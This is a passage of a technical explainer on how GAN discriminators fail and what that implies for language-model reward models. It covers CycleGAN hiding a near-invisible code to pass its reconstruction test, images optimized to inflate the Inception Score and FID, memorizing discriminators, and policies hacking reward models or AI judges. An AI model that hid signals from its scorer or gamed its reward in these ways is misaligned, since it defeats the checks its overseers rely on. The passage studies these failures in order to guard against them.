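The hidden code also let wrong translations pass the reconstruction test. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) trained CycleGAN to turn video-game street scenes into maps that color each pixel by the kind of object it shows. In one case, $F$ labeled a car as part building and part tree, and $G$ still reconstructed the car perfectly.

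### Would a better discriminator have caught it?

One could reply that the discriminator was too small or poorly trained. The formula for the optimal discriminator partly supports this, because it gives a value of zero to any map containing a pattern that never occurs in real maps. A larger discriminator with more training might have come closer to this optimum and penalized the pattern.

Even the optimal discriminator can miss a hidden code. Suppose that real maps carry a faint grain from scanning, in one of 1,000 equally common patterns. A generator could use each pattern to stand for one of 1,000 equally common roof textures. Every pattern would still appear as often as in real maps, so the density ratio would be one and the optimal discriminator would return one half for every map. No discriminator that receives only the map could detect this code, whatever its size. A discriminator that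 does detect a code raises the generator's adversarial loss, but the generator minimizes a weighted sum of losses and will still use the code if the reconstruction loss has a high enough weight.

Bashkirova and colleagues suggest that detection is also hard because the discriminator never receives a real and a fake image with the same content. They added a second discriminator that receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and learns to tell which is fake. Their other defense adds random noise to the map before reconstruction, which scrambles a faint code. They measured how much hidden data remained by replacing each pixel's color in the generated map with the nearest color that real maps use and recording how much the reconstruction error rose.

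| | Rise in error, street scenes | Rise in error, aerial photographs | Map accuracy, street scenes | Map accuracy, aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 27.4 | 21.8 | 22.6% | 23.3% |
| With added noise | 9.2 | 12.3 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| With paired discriminator | 11.4 | 7.5 | 23.7% | 24.1% |
| Supervised model trained on matched pairs | – | – | 40.4% | 30.1% |

Both defenses reduced the hidden data without eliminating it. The version with the paired discriminator still hid some details, such as road markings. Translation improved only slightly, so hidden data was not the main reason CycleGAN's maps were inaccurate.

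Part of the reduction may have a simpler cause. In the street-scene test, Bashkirova and colleagues also cut the weights on the reconstruction loss from 10 to between 1 and 5, which reduces the reward for hiding anything. The test of the noise defense on aerial photographs is better evidence, because it used the original weights and the measure still fell by almost half. The paired discriminator tests the reply only indirectly, since it examines the reconstructed photograph and not the map that contains the code.

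Chu and colleagues proposed storing the extra information openly, for example in a fourth channel of the map image alongside red, green and blue, so that the model would not need to hide details that a map cannot show. Some hidden codes might remain, because Bashkirova and colleagues found one even in translation between two computer-animated actors, where each image has a single correct counterpart.

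### The Inception Score and its frozen classifier

Salimans and colleagues introduced the Inception Score to replace human ratings of generated images. It uses Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. For an image $x$, the network returns a probability $p(y \mid x)$ for each class $y$. Averaging these over all the generated images gives $p(y)$, and the score is

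$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y)\big)\big]\Big)$$

The logarithm of the score equals $H(y) - H(y \mid x)$. The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, which is high when the images cover many classes. The second is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is low when each prediction puts most of its probability on one class. If every prediction puts all its probability on one class and the predictions are spread evenly over $k$ classes, the score is $k$. The score therefore ranges from 1 to 1,000.

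The Inception Score formula does not compare generated images with real ones. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) illustrates the problem with data that are single numbers from two overlapping classes, one centered on −1 and the other on 1. A classifier is most certain about numbers far from 0. A generator would therefore get the best score, higher than that of the real data, by outputting infinitely large numbers, half of them negative and half positive.

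They then built an image generator that exploits the real score:

1. Pick a target class, going through all 1,000 in turn.
2. Start with an image of random pixels.
3. Take 100 small steps, each nudging every pixel in the direction that raises the network's probability for the target class.
4. Output the image and move on to the next class.

Going through the classes in turn maximizes $H(y)$, and the small steps push $H(y \mid x)$ towards zero. Barratt and Sharma also ran the procedure on images from a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, and the images looked no more natural afterwards.

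| Images | Inception Score |
|---|---|
| Random pixels, after optimization | 986 |
| GAN images, after optimization | 900 |
| Real ImageNet photographs | 63 to 66 |
| Real CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 to 11 |

The ImageNet figure may be too low. Barratt and Sharma also report that the network's predictions for these photographs have an average entropy of 1.97 bits, which would imply a score of about 250 if the predictions covered all classes evenly. That is still only a quarter of the optimized noise's score.

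Salimans and colleagues had warned that optimizing the score directly would produce such images. Barratt and Sharma add that researchers also optimize it indirectly, though more slowly, when they use it to choose a network design or decide when to stop training. *Score-Guided Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) tried to avoid the problem by supplementing the usual GAN loss with a similar score from a different network.

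### A blind spot and a frozen target

CycleGAN's discriminator missed the signal that the generator hid in its images, and the cycle-consistency loss rewarded the generator for hiding it. The discriminator kept training on the generator's latest outputs with correct labels, so more frequent updates of the same kind would not necessarily have helped. The remedies are to give the scorer the information it lacks, disrupt the hidden channel, or change the objective that rewards using it. A language model could run into the same problem if it trained on a judge's grades together with another reward, even if developers kept updating the judge.

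Optimizing the Inception Score alone was enough to produce noise that scored well. The scoring network was frozen, so the optimization could keep exploiting any error in it. Updating the network could help here, because a network trained to reject the optimized noise would no longer give it confident class predictions. Frozen reward models have the same weakness, which leads to overoptimization.

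The two problems can also combine. A frozen scorer has blind spots of its own, and freezing makes them permanent.

### Training against image metrics in 2026

The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) largely replaced the Inception Score and does compare generated images with real ones. It takes the internal features that the Inception network computes for each image, and compares their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ in the real and generated sets:

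$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The network is still frozen, and very different sets of images can have the same feature mean and covariance. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) optimized 512 images, starting from noise, to match these statistics for a set of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 of other real photographs. Real photographs score far above zero here because 512 images give a poor estimate of the statistics. A different statistical test on the same features easily distinguished the noise from real photographs, so in this case FID lost the evidence by reducing the features to a mean and covariance.

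Optimizing a frozen metric can still improve a generator. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, made FID practical as a training loss by keeping running statistics over many recent images. Training on it improved visual quality, and one generator reached an FID of 0.72, better than the 1.68 of real validation photographs. Yet people can easily tell the best generators' images from photographs. Generators trained on features from newer networks looked better despite a worse FID.

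Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed that such training can go wrong in *AdvFD*. They found a single noise pattern that visibly damaged a generator's images while lowering its FID from 3.31 to 2.56. They also trained another generator on Inception features alone. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the distance between its images and real ones fell by 29% when measured with Inception features, but rose by 8.5% when measured with features from CLIP, a network not used in training.

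Their remedy adds a feature network that keeps learning to increase the measured distance between real and generated images while the generator learns to reduce it. The table shows results for a generator that also trained against three frozen networks, including Inception. The held-out distance is the average from three other networks, scaled so that real validation photographs score 1.

| Training | FID | Held-out distance |
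|---|---|---|
| Three frozen networks | 1.00 | 8.45 |
| The same, trained for longer | 1.71 | 8.63 |
| With an extra network, frozen | 1.62 | 8.71 |
| With the same extra network, co-trained | 0.79 | 6.03 |
| With an ordinary GAN discriminator | 0.90 | 8.90 |

The extra network helped only when it was co-trained, which is unusually direct evidence for co-training because the network was otherwise the same. But the frozen version also worsened FID, which was part of the training objective, so exploiting the metric cannot fully explain the result. The gains were smaller for some other generators, and a held-out distance of 6.03 is still far from that of real photographs.

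The ordinary discriminator was also co-trained, but it made the held-out distance slightly worse. The co-trained feature network could increase the measured distance simply by making all its features larger. Gao and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the features to a fixed spread on real images. Without the rescaling, FID rose to 10.69 and the held-out distance to 40.54.

A reward can also change during training while the network behind it stays frozen. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) turns FID into a reward for reinforcement learning by scoring each image on how much slightly increasing its share of the current outputs would lower their FID. The same image can therefore receive a lower reward once the policy produces it too often, much as it would from a GAN's discriminator. This discourages repetition, but the policy could still exploit errors in the Inception features.

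## Discriminators that become too strong or memorize their data

A discriminator can also fail by separating real images from generated ones too well. If it separates them perfectly, its output may carry no information about how the generator should improve. If it does so by memorizing its training images, it will also reject real images that were not among them. Researchers addressed the first problem by limiting how steeply the discriminator's output can change with its input, and memorization by randomly altering the images it receives.

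### Perfect discriminators and vanishing gradients

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that a better discriminator made the generator's updates worse. In theory it should help, because the training objective then comes closer to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They trained DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs (passes through the training data), froze its generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator soon reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates. This happened even with the 25-epoch generator, whose images looked remarkably good.

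Geometry explains why a discriminator can become too strong to train the generator. A 64-by-64-pixel color image consists of 12,288 numbers. A generator that starts from 100 random numbers can reach only a thin, 100-dimensional surface in that space, and natural images seem to lie near a thin surface too. Two such surfaces almost never coincide, just as two curves drawn at random on paper may cross at a few points but won't share a stretch. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a perfect discriminator then exists, with a value of 1 around almost every real image and 0 around almost every generated one. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at its maximum of $\log 2$ however close together the surfaces are. Because small changes to a generated image don't affect the discriminator's output, the generator's gradient is zero.

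Real discriminators only approach this limit. Let $s$ be the discriminator's logit for a generated image $x$, so that $D = \sigma(s)$. The gradient that reaches the generator's weights $\theta_G$ is a product of three factors:

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial \theta_G} = \frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial s} \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_G}$$

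The first factor is $-D$ for the original generator loss, $\log(1 - D)$, and $-(1 - D)$ for the non-saturating loss, $-\log D$, which Goodfellow and colleagues recommended instead. The table compares the size of this factor under the two losses.

| Discriminator's value for a generated image | Original loss | Non-saturating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

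When the discriminator outputs 0.001 for a generated image, the non-saturating loss gives a gradient 999 times as large as the saturating loss does. But the gradient is also proportional to the slope of the discriminator's logit with respect to the image, which does not depend on the choice of loss.

Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than $M\epsilon/(1 - \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how far the discriminator is from the perfect one and $M$ bounds how strongly the generator's outputs respond to changes in its weights. In their experiments, the gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator updates.

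With the non-saturating loss, the gradients instead grew and became noisier as the discriminator improved, and the updates made the images noticeably worse unless the generator had already converged. This gradient contains the slope of $D$ divided by $D$. Near a perfect discriminator both are close to zero and consist mostly of error, so their ratio can be huge and point in any direction. If the two errors are independent Gaussian noise, the ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance. Arjovsky and Bottou concede that this independence assumption is too strong.

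They also found a bias towards mode collapse in the non-saturating loss. With an ideal discriminator, its update follows the gradient of

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})$$

The KL term heavily penalizes implausible images but barely penalizes failing to produce some kinds of images. The Jensen-Shannon term has the wrong sign, so it pushes the two distributions apart.

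Their first remedy was to add random noise to the discriminator's inputs. The noise spreads each thin surface into a cloud, and where the clouds overlap, the discriminator cannot separate real images from generated ones perfectly. The generator's images also need noise when the generator is updated. Otherwise the discriminator would train on noisy images, which almost never fall exactly on the generator's surface, while the generator would train only on images that do. Errors on that surface would not raise the discriminator's loss, so the generator could lower its own loss with meaningless images that work as adversarial examples.

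### Limiting the discriminator's slope

Any divergence between noisy distributions depends on how much noise is added, so Arjovsky and Bottou turned to the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose that every real example is the number 0 and the generator always outputs the number $\theta$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ whether $\theta$ is 10 or 0.01, and is zero only when $\theta$ is exactly 0. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, which falls steadily as $\theta$ approaches 0.

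*Wasserstein GAN* (2017), which they wrote with Soumith Chintala, trains a discriminator to measure this distance. The discriminator outputs any number instead of a probability, and the distance is the largest gap in average score that it can achieve under a limit on its slope:

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_{\text{gen}}) = \max_{\|D\|_L \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}[D(x)]$$

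The condition under the maximum is a Lipschitz constraint. A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number $K$ for which $|D(x_1) - D(x_2)| \le K \|x_1 - x_2\|$ holds for all pairs of inputs, and here $K$ may not exceed 1. This rules out the perfect discriminator described above, which jumps from 0 to 1 in the narrow gap between the two surfaces and is flat elsewhere. In the one-number example, the best discriminator that satisfies the constraint is a straight line of slope 1 between $\theta$ and 0, so the generator receives an equally strong gradient however far $\theta$ is from 0.

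Apart from the slope limit, the formula matches the neural net distance of Arora and colleagues, who limited the discriminator's size. A real network has a limited size with or without a slope limit, so their result on limited variety still applies.

Researchers have imposed the slope limit in three main ways. *Wasserstein GAN* uses weight clipping, which moves any weight outside the range from −0.01 to 0.01 to the nearest end of that range after each discriminator update. This keeps the slope below some unknown constant, whose value only rescales the distance. The paper calls clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the constraint. If the range is wide, the weights can take a long time to reach their limits, which slows the discriminator's training. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a narrow range can make gradients vanish or explode and reduces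 the network's capacity. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) found that clipped discriminators learned extremely simple functions that missed much of the structure in the data.

That paper replaced clipping with a gradient penalty. The ideal discriminator has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere on the real and generated data, so the method adds a cost for any other slope to the discriminator's loss:

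$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\Big[\big(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x})\| - 1\big)^2\Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 10 by default. Each $\hat{x}$ is a random point on the straight line between a real example and a generated one. *CANMentor* (2026) still uses the method to train a generator in a system that detects intrusions into vehicle networks.

The third method is spectral normalization, from *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018). Multiplying a vector by a matrix can stretch it by at most the matrix's largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm therefore limits each of these layers to a slope of at most 1. If the functions between the layers also have slopes of at most 1, so does the whole network. The division also scales down the smaller singular values, so a matrix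 with singular values of 4 and 1 ends up with 1 and 0.25. Miyato and colleagues reported images as good as or better than those from earlier stabilization methods on three datasets, including ImageNet, and the method added little computation.

A discriminator with a slope limit no longer computes the density ratio. *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling* (2026) proves that, as the limit loosens, the best discriminator approaches the unconstrained one for the KL divergence. The unconstrained discriminator's score is the logarithm of the density ratio, up to a constant. The proof requires the density ratio to be bounded, which it is not when the distributions of real and generated images do not overlap. The paper suggests loosening the limit gradually during training, but leaves open whether that would improve convergence or image quality.

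### Circling in the Dirac-GAN

A slope limit keeps the generator's gradient from vanishing, but training may still not settle. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, showed this with the one-number example, which they call the Dirac-GAN. Every real example is 0, and the generator always outputs $\theta$. The discriminator has a single weight $\psi$, and its logit for an input $x$ is $\psi x$. With the original GAN objective and a very small learning rate, training follows

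$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \psi\,\sigma(\psi\theta), \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = -\theta\,\sigma(\psi\theta)$$

The only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$. But the rate of change of $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ is $2\theta\psi\sigma(\psi\theta) - 2\psi\theta\sigma(\psi\theta)$, which is zero, so $(\theta, \psi)$ circles the equilibrium forever at a constant distance.

If the generator's output is too high, the discriminator develops a downward slope that pushes it towards 0. The slope is steepest when the output reaches 0, so the output overshoots, and the discriminator begins to reverse its slope only after that. Even a generator that starts exactly on target will move away if the discriminator has any slope, because nothing flattens the slope there. Larger learning rates do not help. The two players spiral outwards if they update simultaneously and settle into a stable cycle if they alternate. Close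 to the equilibrium, this is the same game as the $xy$ counterexample of Salimans and colleagues.

Now add a penalty of $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ on the discriminator's squared slope. Near the equilibrium, where $\sigma(\psi\theta)$ is about one half, the equations become

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \frac{\psi}{2}, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = -\frac{\theta}{2} - \gamma\psi$$

The eigenvalues of this system determine whether small deviations grow or die out:

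$$\lambda_{1,2} = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac{1}{4}}$$

Without the penalty, the eigenvalues are $\pm i/2$, which describes pure rotation. With any positive $\gamma$, both have a negative real part and the deviations shrink to zero. At $\gamma = 1$, the rotation also disappears. The table shows a generator that starts slightly above 0 with a flat discriminator, with all values as percentages of the generator's starting distance.

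| Time, in cycles of the unpenalized game | $\theta$, no penalty | $\psi$, no penalty | $\theta$, $\gamma = 1$ | $\psi$, $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0 | −100 | 53 | −33 |
| 1/2 | −100 | 0 | 18 | −14 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 100 | 5 | −4 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Wasserstein GANs do not generally converge on this example either. The best discriminator's slope must jump between −1 and 1 whenever $\theta$ crosses 0, and a fixed number of updates cannot keep up. The gradient penalty from *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* also fails, because it pulls the slope towards 1 even when the generator is already correct. What works is a penalty that pulls the slope towards zero. Mescheder and colleagues proposed two versions:

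$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}\big[\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big]$$

The $R_1$ penalty applies to real examples and the $R_2$ penalty to generated ones. Mescheder and colleagues proved that, for GANs in general, either penalty makes training converge if it starts close enough to the equilibrium and uses a small enough learning rate. The proof also assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any deviation. Adding noise to the inputs also made the Dirac-GAN converge.

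In experiments on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on celebrity faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, GANs trained without a penalty quickly collapsed, while those trained with the $R_1$ penalty remained stable. On simple two-dimensional data, the new penalties did only slightly better than the older penalty or no penalty. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that the older penalty had worked well in practice even though it failed on their example.

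*Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) stabilizes the Dirac-GAN by penalizing the generator, rather than the discriminator, for moving away from a running average of its own past versions. It proves that training then converges near the equilibrium. The penalty resembles a KL penalty whose reference model slowly follows the policy. It requires no gradient through the discriminator's input, so a language model trained against a co-trained scorer could use a similar penalty. A frozen scorer cannot cause the circling seen in the Dirac-GAN, because it does not respond to the policy.

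### Memorized training images

The formula for the optimal discriminator uses the full distribution of real images, but a discriminator trains on a finite sample. The best discriminator for that sample assigns 1 to each training image and 0 to everything the generator produces, however realistic. The training objective therefore rewards memorization, and a large enough network can come close to memorizing the sample.

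Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, studied this by training StyleGAN2 on subsets of FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs of faces. Training began the same way for every subset size, but FID eventually stopped improving and began to rise, sooner with smaller subsets. With fewer than about 30,000 photographs, the generated images generally lacked both quality and variety.

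At first the discriminator's scores for real and generated images overlapped, but they drifted apart as training continued, and FID began to rise at around the time the overlap disappeared. The scores for real photographs held out of training moved towards those for generated images. The discriminator now relied on only a handful of features, so the generator received very simple gradients and could match those features while still producing nonsense. Adversarial imitation learning runs the same risk when there are few expert demonstrations.

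Karras and colleagues turned the drift into a measure of overfitting. With averages taken over the discriminator's logits,

$$r_v = \frac{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{train}}] - \mathbb{E}[D_{\text{held-out}}]}{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{train}}] - \mathbb{E}[D_{\text{generated}}]}$$

Suppose the discriminator's scores average 2 for training images, 1 for held-out images and −2 for generated images. The measure is then 1/4, and it rises to 3/4 if the held-out average falls to −1. A value of 0 means no overfitting, and a value of 1 means the discriminator scores held-out images no higher on average than generated ones.

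This measure requires setting aside real images, which is a drawback when the dataset is small. Karras and colleagues therefore preferred a second one, $r_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{sign}(D_{\text{train}})]$, which needs only the training images. It works because, under StyleGAN2's loss, the scores of real and generated images move apart symmetrically around zero. They aimed for 0.6, which means 80% of training images have a positive score.

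Their remedy, adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), uses this measure to adjust how often images are altered. Before a real or generated image reaches the discriminator, the program may shift, rotate, rescale or recolor it, applying each transformation with probability $p$. This probability starts at zero. After every four batches, the program raises $p$ slightly if $r_t$ is above the target and lowers it if $r_t$ is below. The discriminator then rarely receives the same version of an image twice, which makes memorization harder.

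The generator may learn to produce altered images. If every image were rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal probability, the discriminator could not determine the original orientation, and the orientation of the generator's images would be random. But if the program rotates only 80% of images this way, 40% of upright photographs stay upright and 20% end up in each of the other three positions. The generator can match those proportions only by producing upright images. More generally, a transformation is safe if the distribution of altered images determines the distribution of the originals. In tests, the generator was unlikely to learn the alterations as long as $p$, the probability of applying a transformation, stayed below 0.8.

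An earlier method, balanced consistency regularization, trained the discriminator to give an image and its altered version the same score. The generator then produced shifted or rotated images, because the discriminator did not penalize them. A reward model trained to ignore some feature of an answer would likewise not penalize the policy when that feature goes wrong.

ADA greatly improved results on small datasets. The table shows results for StyleGAN2 trained from scratch. It includes the kernel inception distance (KID), multiplied by 1,000, because FID is unreliable when there are few real images. Lower is better for both metrics.

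| Images | Number for training | FID, no ADA | FID, ADA | KID, no ADA | KID, ADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from museum artworks | 1,336 | 57.26 | 18.22 | 35.66 | 2.41 |
| Breast cancer tissue | 1,944 | 97.72 | 15.71 | 89.76 | 2.88 |
| Dogs | 4,739 | 19.37 | 7.40 | 9.62 | 1.16 |
| Cats | 5,153 | 5.13 | 3.55 | 1.54 | 0.66 |

Even CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images, turned out to be small enough for the discriminator to overfit. When the generator received the category of each image, ADA reduced FID from 6.96 to 3.49. Further tuning reduced it to 2.42, compared with a previous record of 5.59.

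With 140,000 face images (the full set and its mirror images), every kind of augmentation made the results worse. With only 2,000, the program augmented nearly every image, which exceeded the safe limit, and FID began to worsen once the augmentation probability $p$ passed about 0.5.

Limiting the discriminator's slope worked less well against memorization than adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA). Karras and colleagues compared ADA with spectral normalization, the gradient penalty from *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, and other methods. They put considerable effort into tuning them all, and ADA did significantly better. Shrinking the discriminator generally made the results worse and did not prevent overfitting.

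Without ADA, starting from a GAN already trained on other images improved KID on the museum faces from 35.66 to 3.16. But on small datasets, results soon got worse again as training continued. Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, which may similarly delay memorization without preventing it.

### R3GAN and the relativistic loss

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, combined the two zero-centered penalties with a loss that compares real and generated examples in pairs. The resulting system, R3GAN, is the one that produced all 1,000 combinations of digits in the mode-collapse test. Its discriminator minimizes

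$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(x) - s(G(z))\big)\big] + R_1 + R_2$$

where $s$ is the discriminator's score, $x$ a real example and $G(z)$ a generated one. The generator minimizes the same first term with the two scores swapped. Researchers call this loss relativistic because only the difference between scores matters.

The first term has exactly the form of the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models, with the real example always winning. Its ideal score is still the logarithm of the density ratio. Given outputs $a$ and $b$, one real and one generated, the odds that $a$ is the real one are

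$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(a)\,p_{\text{gen}}(b)}{p_{\text{data}}(b)\,p_{\text{gen}}(a)}$$

The logarithm of these odds is the log density ratio of $a$ minus that of $b$, so an optimal score for each output is its log density ratio plus any constant. A reward model trained to prefer target examples over the policy's outputs would therefore become a discriminator.

The free constant allows the scores to drift without limit, so *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) adds a further penalty to keep them centered.

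According to Huang and colleagues, the ordinary loss may produce a single boundary between all real examples and all generated ones, and the generator can succeed by moving all its outputs to one place just past it. Pairing each output with a real example for comparison keeps a boundary near every real example. They cite earlier theoretical work showing that the relativistic loss has no local minima that correspond to missing modes, while the ordinary loss has exponentially many.

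Training may still fail to reach the minimum. Huang and colleagues proved that the relativistic loss alone does not always converge, and that adding either $R_1$ or $R_2$ makes it converge near the equilibrium. Their test of small networks on the 1,000 combinations of digits showed that they needed both in practice.

| Loss | Penalties | Combinations produced | KL divergence from an even spread |
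|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.93 |
| Relativistic | $R_1$ only | Training failed | – |
| Ordinary | $R_1$ only | Training failed | – |

With $R_1$ alone, the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded, and changing the penalty's strength a thousandfold did not help. Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked the explosion to memorization of the real images. The convergence proof covers only training that starts near the equilibrium. Early in training, the generator's outputs are far from the real data, so a penalty on real images barely affects the discriminator on generated ones. The penalties therefore have to cover generated images as well as real ones.

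R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on FFHQ at 256 by 256 pixels, where StyleGAN2 scored 3.78. On CIFAR-10, it reached 1.96, compared with 2.42 for StyleGAN2 with ADA. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, it scored 2.09 with one pass through the network, while EDM, a diffusion model, scored 2.23 with 79 passes.

Most of the improvement came from newer network designs. In short training runs on FFHQ, StyleGAN2 had an FID of 7.52. Removing its special features raised this to 12.46, the new loss lowered it to 11.65, and modern networks then lowered it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss allowed them to change the networks. The system's images were about as varied as those from diffusion models, or slightly less so. Huang and colleagues did not test it on large ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

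Later image generators have adopted the loss but changed how they compute the penalties. Training a discriminator on its own gradient requires differentiating twice, which is expensive. *Adversarial Flow Models* and *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) estimate the slope from how much the score changes after a small change to the input. For random noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma_\epsilon$ in each coordinate,

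$$\|\nabla D(x)\|^2 \approx \frac{1}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[(D(x + \epsilon) - D(x))^2\big]$$

*AgentGarten* (2026) presents a more efficient way to compute the exact penalties for a discriminator with a small trainable part on top of a frozen network. Some reward models have the same structure.

Results outside standard image generation are less encouraging. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) reports a negative result from adapting R3GAN to fill gaps in time series. *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) generally found relativistic GANs less stable than Wasserstein GANs. On handwritten digits, its relativistic GANs had an average FID of 101.8 with a standard deviation of 184.3, so some runs must have gone very badly. None of these runs used regularization, which fits Huang and colleagues' proof that the loss alone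 may not converge. However, light gradient regularization did not help.

### Applying the remedies to language reward models

Vanishing gradients take a different form for a language model, which receives only a number for each answer. The slope of the scorer doesn't matter, but the spread of scores across the policy's answers does. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves an upper bound on the policy's gradient for a prompt. For any positive $c$, and up to constants, the gradient is at most

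$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{c^2} + c$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the reward, including the KL penalty, across the policy's answers. The best choice of $c$ makes the bound proportional to the cube root of the variance. A perfect discriminator that scores every answer from the policy near zero would therefore leave it with almost no gradient.

GRPO partly hides this problem by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.002 become about −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73, so the update is full-sized. If the difference of 0.001 is only scorer error, the policy learns from noise, much as a GAN's generator does under the non-saturating loss.

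The remedies themselves depend on conditions that language models meet only in part.

| Remedy | What it requires | With a language scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Input noise | Continuous inputs | Possible on the vectors that represent tokens, not on the text |
| Gradient penalty | Continuous inputs and gradients with respect to them | Same, and only with access to the scorer's internals |
| Spectral normalization | Access to the scorer's weights during training | Possible for a reward model, not for a judge offered only as a service |
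| Augmentation | Real examples and alterations that do not hide the original distribution | Difficult, since small edits can change an answer's quality |
| Relativistic loss | Real examples to pair with outputs | Possible if good reference answers exist |
| Held-out score check | Real examples kept out of training | Possible, using held-out answers or comparisons |

The held-out check is the easiest to transfer. For a reward model, developers could compare the average margin between preferred and rejected answers on training comparisons with the margin on held-out ones. But held-out comparisons normally come from the same source as the training data, so the check can detect memorization and still miss errors on unusual answers that the policy finds later.

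As of October 2026, no published study seems to have tested gradient penalties or spectral normalization on a language reward model. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compared seven ways of constraining the weights of transformers, the type of network behind language models, but did not test reward models. Spectral normalization was among the three methods that best combined performance with a strict Lipschitz limit.

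*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) regularizes the policy rather than the reward model. The method steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the policy's weights have little effect on the objective, and the paper links this flatness to the reward model's accuracy. In its experiments, the method did better than a KL penalty with several kinds of reward and prevented policies from hacking an AI judge on mathematical problems. These results support smoothness in the policy's training but don't test whether a smoother scorer would help.

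Other work changes the scorer itself. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lists combining several reward models as one existing approach. Its own method limits how much information about an answer reaches the final score, to filter out features unrelated to people's preferences.

A slope limit alone may not prevent reward hacking. Dividing every score by $K$ has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying $\beta$ by $K$, so a limit that only shrank the scores would add nothing to a KL penalty. To help, the limit would have to lower the scores of overrated answers more than those of good ones. It could also make small but important errors harder to penalize. Changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong, and a scorer that must give similar scores to similar inputs may be unable to lower the score enough.

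## Adversarial imitation: when the discriminator is the agent's reward

Adversarial imitation learning resembles language model training more closely than image GANs do, because the agent receives only a number from the discriminator and learns from it by reinforcement learning. Research on these agents found two problems that were less obvious in image GANs. First, the formula that converts the discriminator's output into a reward can favor the wrong behavior even when the discriminator makes no errors. Second, as the agent improves, the discriminator tends to rely on features that have nothing to do with the task.

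### Occupancy measures and the GAIL training loop

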